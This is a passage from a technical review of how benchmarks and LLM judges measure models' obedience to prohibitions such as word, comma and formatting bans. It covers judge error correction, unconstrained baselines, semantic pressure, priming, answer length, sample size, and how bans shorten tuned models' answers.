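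Neither IF-RewardBench nor MCJudgeBench has a category for prohibitions, and SEQUOR leaves out constraints on content, so the most direct evidence on topic bans is the 200 replies that Castricato and colleagues labelled. Those replies only concern named things, and how well judges handle a vaguer ban, such as the one on prices, is much less certain.

### Where wrong verdicts come from

Some errors come from the judge's instructions. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a test of whether voice assistants keep secrets, gives its judge examples of borderline replies with the correct verdicts. In one example, the secret is that the user had a car accident. The reply "I don't think I mentioned the specific type of car accident" counts as keeping the secret. A similar reply, which adds that the accident must have been a significant event, counts as a leak, with the stated reason that it contains the keyword "car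 accident". But the first reply contains those words too. The second presumably counts as a leak because it comments on the accident, but the judge has to infer that.

Judges also miss violations in long answers that mostly comply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research reports and programming tasks. One requirement limited all the information in a report to the years 2019 to 2023, effectively banning other years, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed a report that broke it. GPT-5.4 passed a program because some of its tests followed a rule, and ignored the tests that broke it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often judges make such mistakes.

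In another example from the same work, a judge replaced the rule with a more familiar one. The rule required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because the user had written in English. A judge could make the same mistake with the price ban by passing an answer that states a price because the user had asked for it.

Negative wording also makes judging harder. If the question is "Does the answer avoid discussing prices?", the judge has to answer "no" when it finds a price. A similar problem arises when a scoring criterion describes a fault, because a bad answer "meets" it. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of scoring criteria, and *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, both include long explanations of this for their judges.

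*TriggerBench* (2026), a test of whether models remember to act on earlier instructions, simplifies the judge's task. When the model is supposed to stay silent, the judge only decides whether the unwanted behaviour is present, and a "yes" counts as a failure. If a model were told not to discuss prices, for example, the judge would be asked "Does the answer discuss prices?" Judges can handle some negation if they check one thing at a time. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a study of negated questions, the judge checked each criterion in a separate call, and its verdicts closely matched those of three researchers.

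Fluent writing can also sway a judge. In LLMBar's lexical pairs, the answer that followed the rule came from a small, weak model, and the answer that broke it was usually better written. ChatGPT chose the answer that followed the rule only 28.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the instruction stated that the rule mattered more than quality.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. In the study by Castricato and colleagues, GPT-4 was the judge and also had the lowest violation rate of the models tested. Humans checked 50 of GPT-4's replies, which could have revealed any favouritism, but the researchers reported agreement only for all four models combined.

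Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 85.3% when judging answers from another Qwen model. It would have scored about the same by passing every answer, so the result is poor evidence of favouritism. Still, using a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution.

### Getting better verdicts

The most useful step is to write down the boundary, with examples on both sides and reasons that distinguish them. For the price ban, the judge's instructions might list "affordable" as a violation because it makes a claim about cost, and "Stay at the Ritz" as acceptable because it does not. The model under test should receive the same boundary, as it should for bans on a word's other forms.

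Requiring the judge to quote the offending passage before it gives a verdict also helps, because a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer and a person can review it in seconds. This mainly catches violations reported by mistake, since a judge that overlooks a remark about cost has nothing to quote. For long answers, asking about each paragraph separately should make a passing remark harder to miss. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they explained their reasoning and when they checked one criterion at a time instead of a whole list.

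On 506 difficult verdicts that people had labelled, four language-model judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. A benchmark should therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person.

Running one judge several times helps less. In IF-RewardBench, taking the majority of five runs raised the correlation between GLM-4.6's rankings and human rankings of answers from 0.42 to 0.48, and more than seven runs brought no further gain. Repeated runs also show how consistent a judge is. In MCJudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts across five runs on about 5% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on about 35%.

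None of these measures shows how many errors remain. To estimate that number, people have to label a sample of answers, including some that the judge passed.

### Correcting a violation rate

A labelled sample also makes it possible to correct the violation rate. Let $a$ be the judge's false-pass rate, the share of answers breaking the ban that it passes. Let $b$ be its false-violation rate, the share of obedient answers that it fails. If the true violation rate is $v$, the judge will report a rate $o$ made up of the violations it catches and the obedient answers it wrongly fails:

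$$o = v(1-a) + (1-v)\,b$$

Solving for $v$ gives:

$$v=\frac{o-b}{1-a-b}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals.

Suppose a judge reports that 200 of 1,000 answers discussed prices. For illustration, give it the error rates of gpt-oss-120b in SEQUOR, a false-pass rate of 0.7% and a false-violation rate of 11.5%. The corrected rate is:

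$$v=\frac{0.200-0.115}{1-0.007-0.115}=\frac{0.085}{0.878}\approx 0.097$$

The true violation rate is about 10%, half of what the judge reported. The 1,000 answers divide up like this:

| | Judge reports a violation | Judge reports compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban broken | 96 | 1 | 97 |
| Ban obeyed | 104 | 799 | 903 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

More than half of the violations the judge reports are false, even though it is correct about 90% of the time. Obedient answers are so much more common than violations that a modest error rate on them produces more false reports than there are real violations.

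A judge that misses passing remarks would instead understate the violation rate. If it passed 30% of responses that broke the prohibition and flagged 2% of those that obeyed it, the same reported 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 26%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the 11.5% came from 100 labelled answers, the judge's real false-violation rate could plausibly be between 5% and 18%, which would put the corrected violation rate between 3% and 16%. With 1,000 labelled answers, the corrected rate would be between about 8% and 12%. Uncertainty about the other two figures would widen both ranges a little. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is barely better than guessing.

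The formula can give a negative rate. If the judge had reported violations in only 8% of answers, the corrected rate would be about −4%. A result that far below zero suggests that the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of answer or ban.

The same problem can affect comparisons between models if one set of error rates is used for all of them, because this assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on each. Suppose one chatbot responds to questions about cost with "I can't discuss prices", while another changes the subject. A judge that counts any mention of prices will wrongly fail the first chatbot much more often, and a shared correction would leave it looking less obedient than it is. Each model therefore needs its own labelled sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

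## Comparing violations with what the model would have written anyway

Even an accurate violation rate doesn't show whether the prohibition changed the model's output. A model told not to use the word "marmalade" in an essay on tax law will almost certainly comply, but it would have left the word out anyway. To measure the prohibition's effect, a benchmark also has to run the prompt without it and record the unconstrained rate, the share of those answers that contain the forbidden item.

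*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) makes this comparison for 1,000-word essays by twelve models. When the prompt banned Markdown formatting, eleven of the twelve used no headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. Without the ban, GPT-4.1 had used about six of these features per 1,000 words, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 had used none. All three would get a perfect score on a benchmark, although only GPT-4.1 had to change its formatting to comply.

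### Absolute and relative suppression

Let $u$ be the unconstrained rate and $v$ the violation rate on the same prompts. Absolute suppression is the fall from one to the other in percentage points. Relative suppression is that fall as a share of the unconstrained rate:

$$\text{absolute}=u-v \qquad\qquad \text{relative}=\frac{u-v}{u}=1-\frac{v}{u}$$

Imagine two models that each write 100 descriptions of a dinner in Lyon, first freely and then with a ban on the word "delicious".

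| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with "delicious", no ban | 60 | 8 |
| Answers with "delicious", despite the ban | 6 | 6 |
| Compliance | 94% | 94% |
| Absolute suppression | 54 points | 2 points |
| Relative suppression | 90% | 25% |

The models have the same compliance rate, but the ban had a large effect on model A and hardly any on model B. Either model would suit someone who only needs dinner descriptions without "delicious", but model A is the better choice for someone who plans to ban other words, because model B may do much worse with a word it uses often.

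Absolute suppression can't exceed the unconstrained rate, so it is always small for a rare word. Relative suppression is unreliable for rare words, since one or two answers can change it a lot, and it is undefined when the unconstrained rate is zero. If every unconstrained answer contains the item, relative suppression equals the compliance rate. IFEval's comma bans come close to this, because almost any English text of a few paragraphs contains a comma, but its word bans range from words the model would probably use to words it almost never would.

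One solution is to choose prompts that make every model likely to produce the forbidden item. In the Taboo game, Candussio and colleagues found that only 25% to 34% of descriptions followed the rules when the prompt didn't state them, so Gemma's 91% with the rules stated was a real change. Castricato and colleagues used conversations that led towards the forbidden thing, and without a ban, all four of their original models mentioned it in 33% or 34% of replies. The ban reduced this to 13% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. For OpenHermes-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 33% to 36%, so its 64% compliance rate with the ban doesn't show partial obedience.

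Some of that rise could come from polite refusals that name the forbidden thing, if the judge counted them as violations. Models write such refusals only when there is a ban, so counting them raises the violation rate but not the unconstrained rate, which makes the ban seem less effective than it was.

The two prompts should also differ only in whether they include the ban. Freeburg measured how often four models used em dashes under three conditions, and the table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

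| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The middle row is the right baseline for the em dash ban because the Markdown ban can also reduce em dashes, even though it doesn't mention them. Claude and GPT-5.4 both complied fully. Claude's em dash count fell eleven times as much as GPT-5.4's from the first row to the last, but nearly all of that drop came from the Markdown ban. Measured from the middle row, the em dash ban removed 53% of GPT-4.1's em dashes and 67% of DeepSeek's, while Claude and GPT-5.4 had too few left for a useful comparison.

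### Violations at different levels of semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* examines how the violation rate depends on the unconstrained rate. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 2,500 prompts that each call for one word. Some are idioms, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___", and others require facts or common sense ("You use scissors to ___ paper"). A further set of creative prompts has less predictable answers. The ban names the expected word, as in "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." The model answered each prompt 16 times, giving 40,000 samples.

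Because the answers are one word long, the unconstrained rate can come directly from the model's probabilities, without counting samples. The study calls this rate semantic pressure, or $P_0$. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the spellings of the target word $X$, with different capitalization and with or without a space in front. Call this list $S(X)$.
2. For each spelling $s$, find the probability that the model begins its answer to the prompt $q$ with it. Multiply this by the probability that the word ends there, so that "bookcase" doesn't count towards "book".
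3. Add up the results.

$$P_0=\sum_{s\in S(X)} p(s\mid q)\;p(\text{word ends}\mid q,s)$$

The same calculation with the ban in the prompt gives $P_1$, and $P_0-P_1$ is the absolute suppression for that prompt.

Violations became much more common as pressure rose:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
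| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

For the same model and the same kind of instruction, a benchmark made from the prompts in the first row would show about 95% compliance, and one made from the last row would show 56%. The ban still clearly had an effect in the last row. Without it, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time, so relative suppression was at least 45%.

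The study also fitted a curve to the violation rate:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

At a pressure of 0.1 the curve gives a violation rate of about 6%, and at 0.9 about 39%. Compliance is therefore much better at low pressure, but the ban has a smaller relative effect there. It cuts violations by about a third at 0.1, from 10% to 6%, and by more than half at 0.9, from 90% to 39%.

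The curve is only a rough guide. About three-quarters of the prompts are in the first and last rows, and the observed rate barely changes between the two rows covering 0.4 to 0.8, while the curve climbs steadily. The curve also gives a violation rate of about 5% at zero pressure, but a curve of this shape can't reach zero, so this isn't good evidence that bans backfire on words the model would never use.

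### Does naming a word make it more likely?

People told not to think of a white bear often think of one. A ban might affect a language model similarly, because it puts the forbidden word in the prompt. If this effect, called priming, were strong enough, the violation rate would exceed the unconstrained rate.

The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, from January 2026, blamed priming for 87.5% of the 504 failures it analysed. It classed a failure as priming if either of two things was true:

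- The model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next step of the calculation.
- The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word.

In one example, the model had to complete "By the ___" without using "book". It gave "book" an attention weight of 0.30 and "do not" a weight of 0.11, and then answered "book". The study advised against naming the forbidden word, suggesting "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris".

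But it hadn't checked how often the same signs appeared when the model obeyed. The revised version, from November 2026, did:

| Sign of priming | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the word than to the negation | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |

The attention pattern was slightly more common in successes, so it can't explain the failures, and the revised version withdrew the claim that priming was the main cause. The second sign was about twice as common in failures, which suggests that some priming occurs. Still, in nearly three-quarters of failures, the ban failed to make the word unlikely enough, rather than making it more likely.

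The revision corrected other mistakes too. The first version had left out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. It had also calculated its confidence intervals as if 16 answers to one prompt were as informative as answers to 16 different prompts. Between versions, the violation rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4% at the lowest pressures and from 46.3% to 43.9% at the highest. The revision also changed how the prompts were built, so it isn't possible to tell which change lowered the rates.

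Both versions trace the failures to the last few of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward network pushes towards the forbidden word and attention pushes against it. The first version reported that attention pushed against the word more strongly in failures than in successes, but not enough to prevent it. In the revised results, attention pushed against the word less strongly in failures. The revision also found that, at equal pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. This difference is less informative than it sounds, because failures are most likely where the word's probability has stayed high.

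Mann, Saxena and colleagues argue more strongly in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) that bans backfire. They gave nine open models an instruction such as "Do not mention the Eiffel", followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word at the end. They treat the probability after the longest texts as the model's natural rate, and for most models the probability was higher than that soon after the ban.

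That baseline is a poor substitute for the rate without a ban. "Eiffel" would probably become less likely as the text moved away from a trip to Paris, with or without a ban. Mann and colleagues also define a better comparison, using matched prompts without the ban, but their main results use the other baseline. Even with that baseline, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models they tested, showed little or no backfiring.

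Removing the ban also removes the forbidden word from the prompt, so comparing two prompts can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it. Separating them requires a third prompt that mentions the word without banning it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used all three types of prompt with Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could detect a banned concept in the model's internal activations much more easily than a concept the prompt never mentioned. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, average attention to the concept was slightly lower when it was banned than when it was only mentioned, although a few parts of the model showed the opposite.

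Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that used the forbidden concept, so the concept was detectable inside the model even when it obeyed. An internal trace of the forbidden word is therefore not a sign of failure, and neither is the attention pattern in the Qwen study. The clearest evidence of backfiring would be a model producing the forbidden content more often with the prohibition than without it. Only OpenHermes-7B did so here, and the increase was small.

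### Longer answers break more bans

Answer length affects both rates. If each word of an answer has a 0.2% chance of being the banned one, 82% of 100-word answers will avoid it by chance, but only 37% of 500-word answers will. Two models that use the word at the same rate could therefore get very different compliance scores because one writes longer answers.

A ban can also appear to suppress a word when it only shortens the answers. Suppose a model writes 500 words without the ban and 100 with it, but its chance of using the word stays at 0.2% per word. The share of answers containing the word falls from 63% to 18%, an apparent relative suppression of 71%. A benchmark should therefore report the average length under both conditions and the number of occurrences per 1,000 words.

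The rate per 1,000 words can't replace the share of answers that comply, though. With both bans in place, GPT-4.1 used about a third as many em dashes as it had without them, but it still used 3.86 per 1,000 words. If those were scattered at random, only about 2% of 1,000-word essays would have none.

The rate per word can also change with length. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics, GPT-4.1's rate under the em dash ban rose to 6.97 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6's rate without the ban also rose, to 12.91 per 1,000 words, but the model still used no em dashes under the ban.

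Real answers don't fit these calculations exactly, because words tend to cluster. A description that mentions wine once is likely to mention it again. For the same average rate, clustering leaves more answers without any prohibited words than the calculations suggest.

### How many prompts are enough

Small benchmarks leave a lot of room for chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a compliance rate $c$ measured on $n$ prompts is:

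$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 prompts.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula is too optimistic for small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 79% to 96% for 45 successes out of 50. For 50 out of 50 it gives 93% to 100%, so a model with no observed violations could still break the ban in up to about 7% of answers.

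Bowyer and colleagues also recommend treating each part of a benchmark separately. Only a few dozen of IFEval's 541 prompts contain a word ban, so its score for word bans is imprecise.

Suppression is harder to measure than compliance because it depends on two uncertain rates. Suppose a word appears in 30% of answers without a ban and 10% with one, on 50 prompts each. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the 20-point drop has a margin of error of about 15 points. Using the same 50 prompts for both conditions reduces the margin because some of the variation between prompts cancels out. If every prompt that produced a violation also produced the word without the ban, the margin falls to about 11 points.

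Sampling more answers per prompt helps less. It shows how consistently the model handles each prompt, but a benchmark with ten prompts still tests only ten situations.

### When the prompt changes slightly

A model can also obey a ban under one wording of a prompt and break it under another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports two IFEval++ figures each for word bans and comma bans across six models. Each IFEval prompt belongs to a group of ten versions. The first figure appears to be an average over all ten versions, and the second is the share of groups in which the model succeeded on every version.

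| Model | Word bans, average | Word bans, all ten | Comma bans, average | Comma bans, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 75.0% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 72.9% | 99.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 75.0% | 96.8% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.4% | 77.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 94.4% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.2% | 52.1% | 93.8% | 67.9% |
| Average | 94.3% | 69.8% | 97.9% | 86.6% |

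On average, the models broke at least one word ban in about 30% of the groups. But in those groups they still obeyed roughly eight of the ten versions, so most of these failures don't come from bans the models could never follow. Small differences between models mean little here because the percentages are consistent with a total of only 48 word-ban groups, which means GPT-5 obeyed all ten versions in just one more group than Gemini.

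Some of the inconsistency is random variation, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Across all types of instruction, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 92.1% of the original prompts. When the researchers ran each original prompt ten times, it succeeded every time on 85.6% of them. When they ran ten different versions of each prompt instead, it succeeded on all ten in 71.0% of cases. The changed prompts therefore explain more of the fall from 92.1% to 71.0% than random variation does.

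Rewording alone lowered success the least. In smaller groups with the original prompt and three reworded versions, Llama succeeded on all four in 88.9% of cases. The figure was 80.0% when the three versions added an extra requirement, and 80.6% when they changed a detail of the task or the instruction. GPT-5 followed the same pattern, with 90.4% for rewording, 86.5% for extra requirements and 88.7% for changed details.

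Compliance may have dropped more for word bans than for comma bans partly because of how the researchers varied the prompts. When an instruction had a setting, such as a list of forbidden words, they had a language model change it. A comma ban has no setting, so they changed the task instead. Some versions of a word ban can therefore forbid different words from the original, and in a story about a night raid, a ban on "night" is much harder to follow than a ban on "coop". Without measuring how often the model would use each version's forbidden words if they were allowed, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from harder words and how much from the model's sensitivity to small changes.

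## Base and tuned models under the same prohibitions

A base model and its tuned version can get different compliance scores even if tuning taught the model nothing about prohibitions. The two share an architecture and most of their training, but they need different prompts, and they differ in whether they answer at all, when they stop and how much they write. Any of these differences can change the score, so comparing the two doesn't directly measure how tuning affects obedience.

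### What else changes between the two versions

Tuned models receive requests in a chat template. Base models learn from plain text, so researchers usually format the request as a document for the model to continue. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2024) puts "Q:" before each request and "A:" after it.

Prompt format can greatly affect how base and tuned models compare. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that a base model completing a text scored 0.116 higher than its tuned version answering through a chat interface, on a test where most systems scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The test did not involve prohibitions, but the comparison changed the model and the prompt format together, as most comparisons of violation rates do.

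A base model may also continue the request instead of answering it. Suppose the prompt is "Explain what causes the tides. Do not use any commas." If the base model writes "Explain what causes the seasons. Do not use any semicolons.", a comma checker reports compliance, even though the model has explained nothing. If it explains the tides without commas but then adds a second question about "Mars, Venus and Mercury", the checker reports a violation.

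| What the base model does | Effect on its compliance score |
|---|---|
| Continues with more requests | Raises it, unless the model copies out a banned word |
| Keeps writing after the answer | Lowers it, since the text is longer |
| Stops after a few words | Raises it |
| Repeats one sentence many times | Usually raises it, compared with varied text of the same length |
| Uses few headings or bullet points anyway | Raises it on format bans |
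| Misreads an unfamiliar prompt format | Usually lowers it |

Worked examples in the prompt lead a base model to answer, but the model also imitates them. Examples without commas would make a comma ban easier to obey, whereas COGNAC's three passages about dogs made it harder to avoid writing about dogs.

Base models vary widely in how often they fail to answer. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) scored whether a model's output looked like an answer, with 1 as the maximum. LLaMA-7B, an early base model, scored 0.34, and the tuned GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.90. But the larger LLaMA-13B, also a base model, scored 0.81, so evaluators have to measure this problem for each model.

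In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a judge preferred the base model Llama-2-7B to its tuned version in 2.4% of comparisons. This rose to 24.4% when the researchers adjusted the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to end its answer as it went on, penalized repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. None of them refers to what the prompt asks for, so part of what looks like better instruction-following in tuned models is just stopping on time and not repeating text.

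Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in the first stage of training, so some models labelled "base" have already had some training in following instructions. Comparing such a model with its tuned version would understate the effect of the later tuning.

A fairer comparison would cut the base model's text at the end of its first answer and count non-answers separately. It would also run both versions with and without the ban, since they can produce the banned output at different rates even when it is allowed.

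### Few published scores separate the bans

Scores that compare a model's base and tuned versions on word bans or comma bans alone are hard to find. Stolfo and colleagues come closest, having tested the base versions of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on 163 IFEval prompts about format, including comma bans. But they report one combined score for the base models, which also covers instructions such as writing in JSON or adding a title. They break down results by instruction only for tuned models, and they tested word bans only on tuned models.

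Other comparisons are less specific. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which studies models whose training text ends in a given year, compares base and tuned versions by their average IFEval performance. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) breaks IFEval scores down by type of constraint, but its "base model" has already had preference tuning, so the comparison shows what a later stage of training adds.

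An overall score also doesn't show how many passes are accidental. When Stolfo and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt, tuned models still passed about 10% of the format checks, for example by rewording a sentence that needed no commas. *DIAL* (2026) found a similar rate on the full set of IFEval prompts. Accidental passes are probably more common for prohibitions than for requirements, because a model is much more likely to leave out a comma by chance than to put a title in double angle brackets.

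This can make the overall gain from tuning a poor guide to the gain on bans. Imagine a test with 20 comma bans and 80 formatting requirements:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Comma bans obeyed | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Requirements met | 8 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Overall score | 20% | 70% |

The overall score rises by 50 points, but obedience to the prohibitions rises by only 10. Some of the base model's 12 successes may be responses that didn't answer the question.

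### What a ban costs a tuned model

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, compared base and tuned models under the same bans, but they measured how complete the answers were instead of how often the models obeyed. They wrote 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." To each request they added one of eight instructions:

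- no commas
- no colons
- no semicolons
- no bullet points, numbered lists or dashes used as lists
- no "the"
- no "however", "therefore", "moreover", "furthermore" or "additionally"
- no commas or colons
- no commas or lists

A judge then received the answers written with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and rated the completeness of each from 1 to 10. The table shows the average loss in completeness across all eight bans for seven tuned models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

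| Tuned model | Loss of completeness | Pairs where the unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper's headline range of losses is 14% to 48%, but the 14% is Mistral's loss with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the same judge for every model, losses range from 17% to 48%.

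The models mostly obeyed the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B followed seven of the eight between 92% and 100% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 followed all eight between 83% and 100% of the time. Llama obeyed the remaining instruction, a ban on colons, in only 65.8% of answers, often because it wrote headings like "Step 1:". When the prompt also banned commas, Llama obeyed both bans 98.3% of the time, apparently because the comma ban made it drop the headings that contained colons.

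Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers. If a ban rules out something a template needs, the model falls back on a short, plain answer. When commas were banned, for example, Llama's answers shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

The results for semicolons fit this explanation less well. Llama never broke the semicolon ban, but its responses were 26% less complete, even though an explanation of photosynthesis hardly needs semicolons. Perhaps any added sentence beginning "Do not use" makes these models write less. Banning an irrelevant word such as "marmalade" would test this, but the study has no such control.

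Bans that companies might use also made answers less complete. One told the model not to open with phrases like "Certainly!" or "Great question!" Completeness fell by 18% for Llama and 40% for Qwen, whose average answer went from 448 words to 113. The researchers say this instruction places no limit on the rest of the answer, but it also includes "Start directly with the first substantive sentence of your answer", which a model could reasonably take as a request to be brief.

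### Judging one answer or two

The measured loss in quality depends heavily on the judging method. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the eight bans lowered quality by an average of 3.5%. When it compared them side by side, the average loss was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, the losses were 0% and 12.9%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that single-answer judging misses most of the damage, because a short answer can be accurate and well written. Without the fuller answer next to it, the judge doesn't notice what is missing. That is plausible, but the two judging prompts also asked for different things:

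| | One answer at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Informativeness, depth, clarity, helpfulness | Completeness and usefulness |
| Formatting | Tells the judge to ignore it | Rewards "structured explanation" |
| Use of the scale | Describes each range of scores | Also tells the judge to "be discriminating" |

Including clarity as a criterion makes the loss smaller, because a short answer can be clear. Rewarding structure makes the loss larger, especially when the prohibition is on lists. To find out how much of the gap comes from seeing two answers, the researchers would have to use the same criteria for single answers and for pairs.

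Side-by-side judging also tends to make judges more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing two answers strengthens judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. Since bans make answers shorter, this preference would exaggerate how much bans reduce answer quality.

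By contrast, single scores can be too coarse to separate answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well. When judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. Identical scores were right for those pairs, but a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss some real differences.

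This may be why Stolfo and colleagues found almost no loss of quality when they told Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to leave out a word. They had GPT-4o check each answer separately against about five yes/no questions. Their bans were also milder, since they came from IFEval's keyword lists, which rarely include a word as common as "the".

Ten human evaluators with graduate training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers without being told which answer had been written under a ban. Their completeness ratings were lower for the answers written under a ban, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the judges' figures. However, like the judges, the evaluators saw the answers side by side, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that this makes people as well as models more sensitive to wordiness and tone.

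Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues answer that objection by reporting that ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of conciseness and readability. But their average for information omits correctness, which fell least of the four criteria they list for it. With correctness included, information still fell 1.3 to 2.0 times as much.

They also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and look for them in the restricted one. Only 49.8% appeared there. The restrictions may not explain all of the missing claims, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, and the study doesn't measure by how much. Mistral's results under the ban on lists suggest that two such answers may have few claims in common. Its answers were 5% longer than without the ban and the judge rated them almost as complete, yet they contained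 only 59% of the original claims. Under the comma ban, when Mistral's answers were less than half as long, they contained 50%.

The loss is therefore probably real and larger than 3.5%, but 23% may be too high. It would be better to list the facts a good answer needs before generating any answers, then check each answer against the list separately. This would give the judge a reference without giving it a longer answer to compare against.

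### Rewriting the answer, and predicting its length

A short answer could mean the model can't write at length under the ban, or that it can but doesn't. To separate these explanations, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three tuned models answer ten of the requests freely, then rewrite their own answers under a ban on commas or "the". The table shows the length of the restricted answers as a share of the unrestricted ones.

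| Model | Commas, direct | Commas, rewritten | "The", direct | "The", rewritten | Both bans, direct | Both bans, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 100% | 46% | 92% | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 86% | 57% | 95% | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 40% | 16% | 79% | 13% | 59% |

In one case, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words without a ban and in 55 words when it had to avoid "the" from the start. When it rewrote the 402-word answer to avoid "the", the new version had 323 words and kept the original seven steps.

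The experiment shows that Llama and Mistral can write long answers under these bans. Qwen had more trouble without commas, so its short answers may partly reflect a limit in its ability. But only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive, so some of the recovery in length may come from that instruction. Adding it to the direct prompt would have been a simple check. The recovery figures measure only length, not quality or obedience.

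The researchers call the short answers a planning failure, and they looked for signs of the plan inside the models. They took the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict the length of the answer. The prompts were the 40 requests in three versions, with no ban, a comma ban and a ban on "the". If $y_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average length, the probe's score is:

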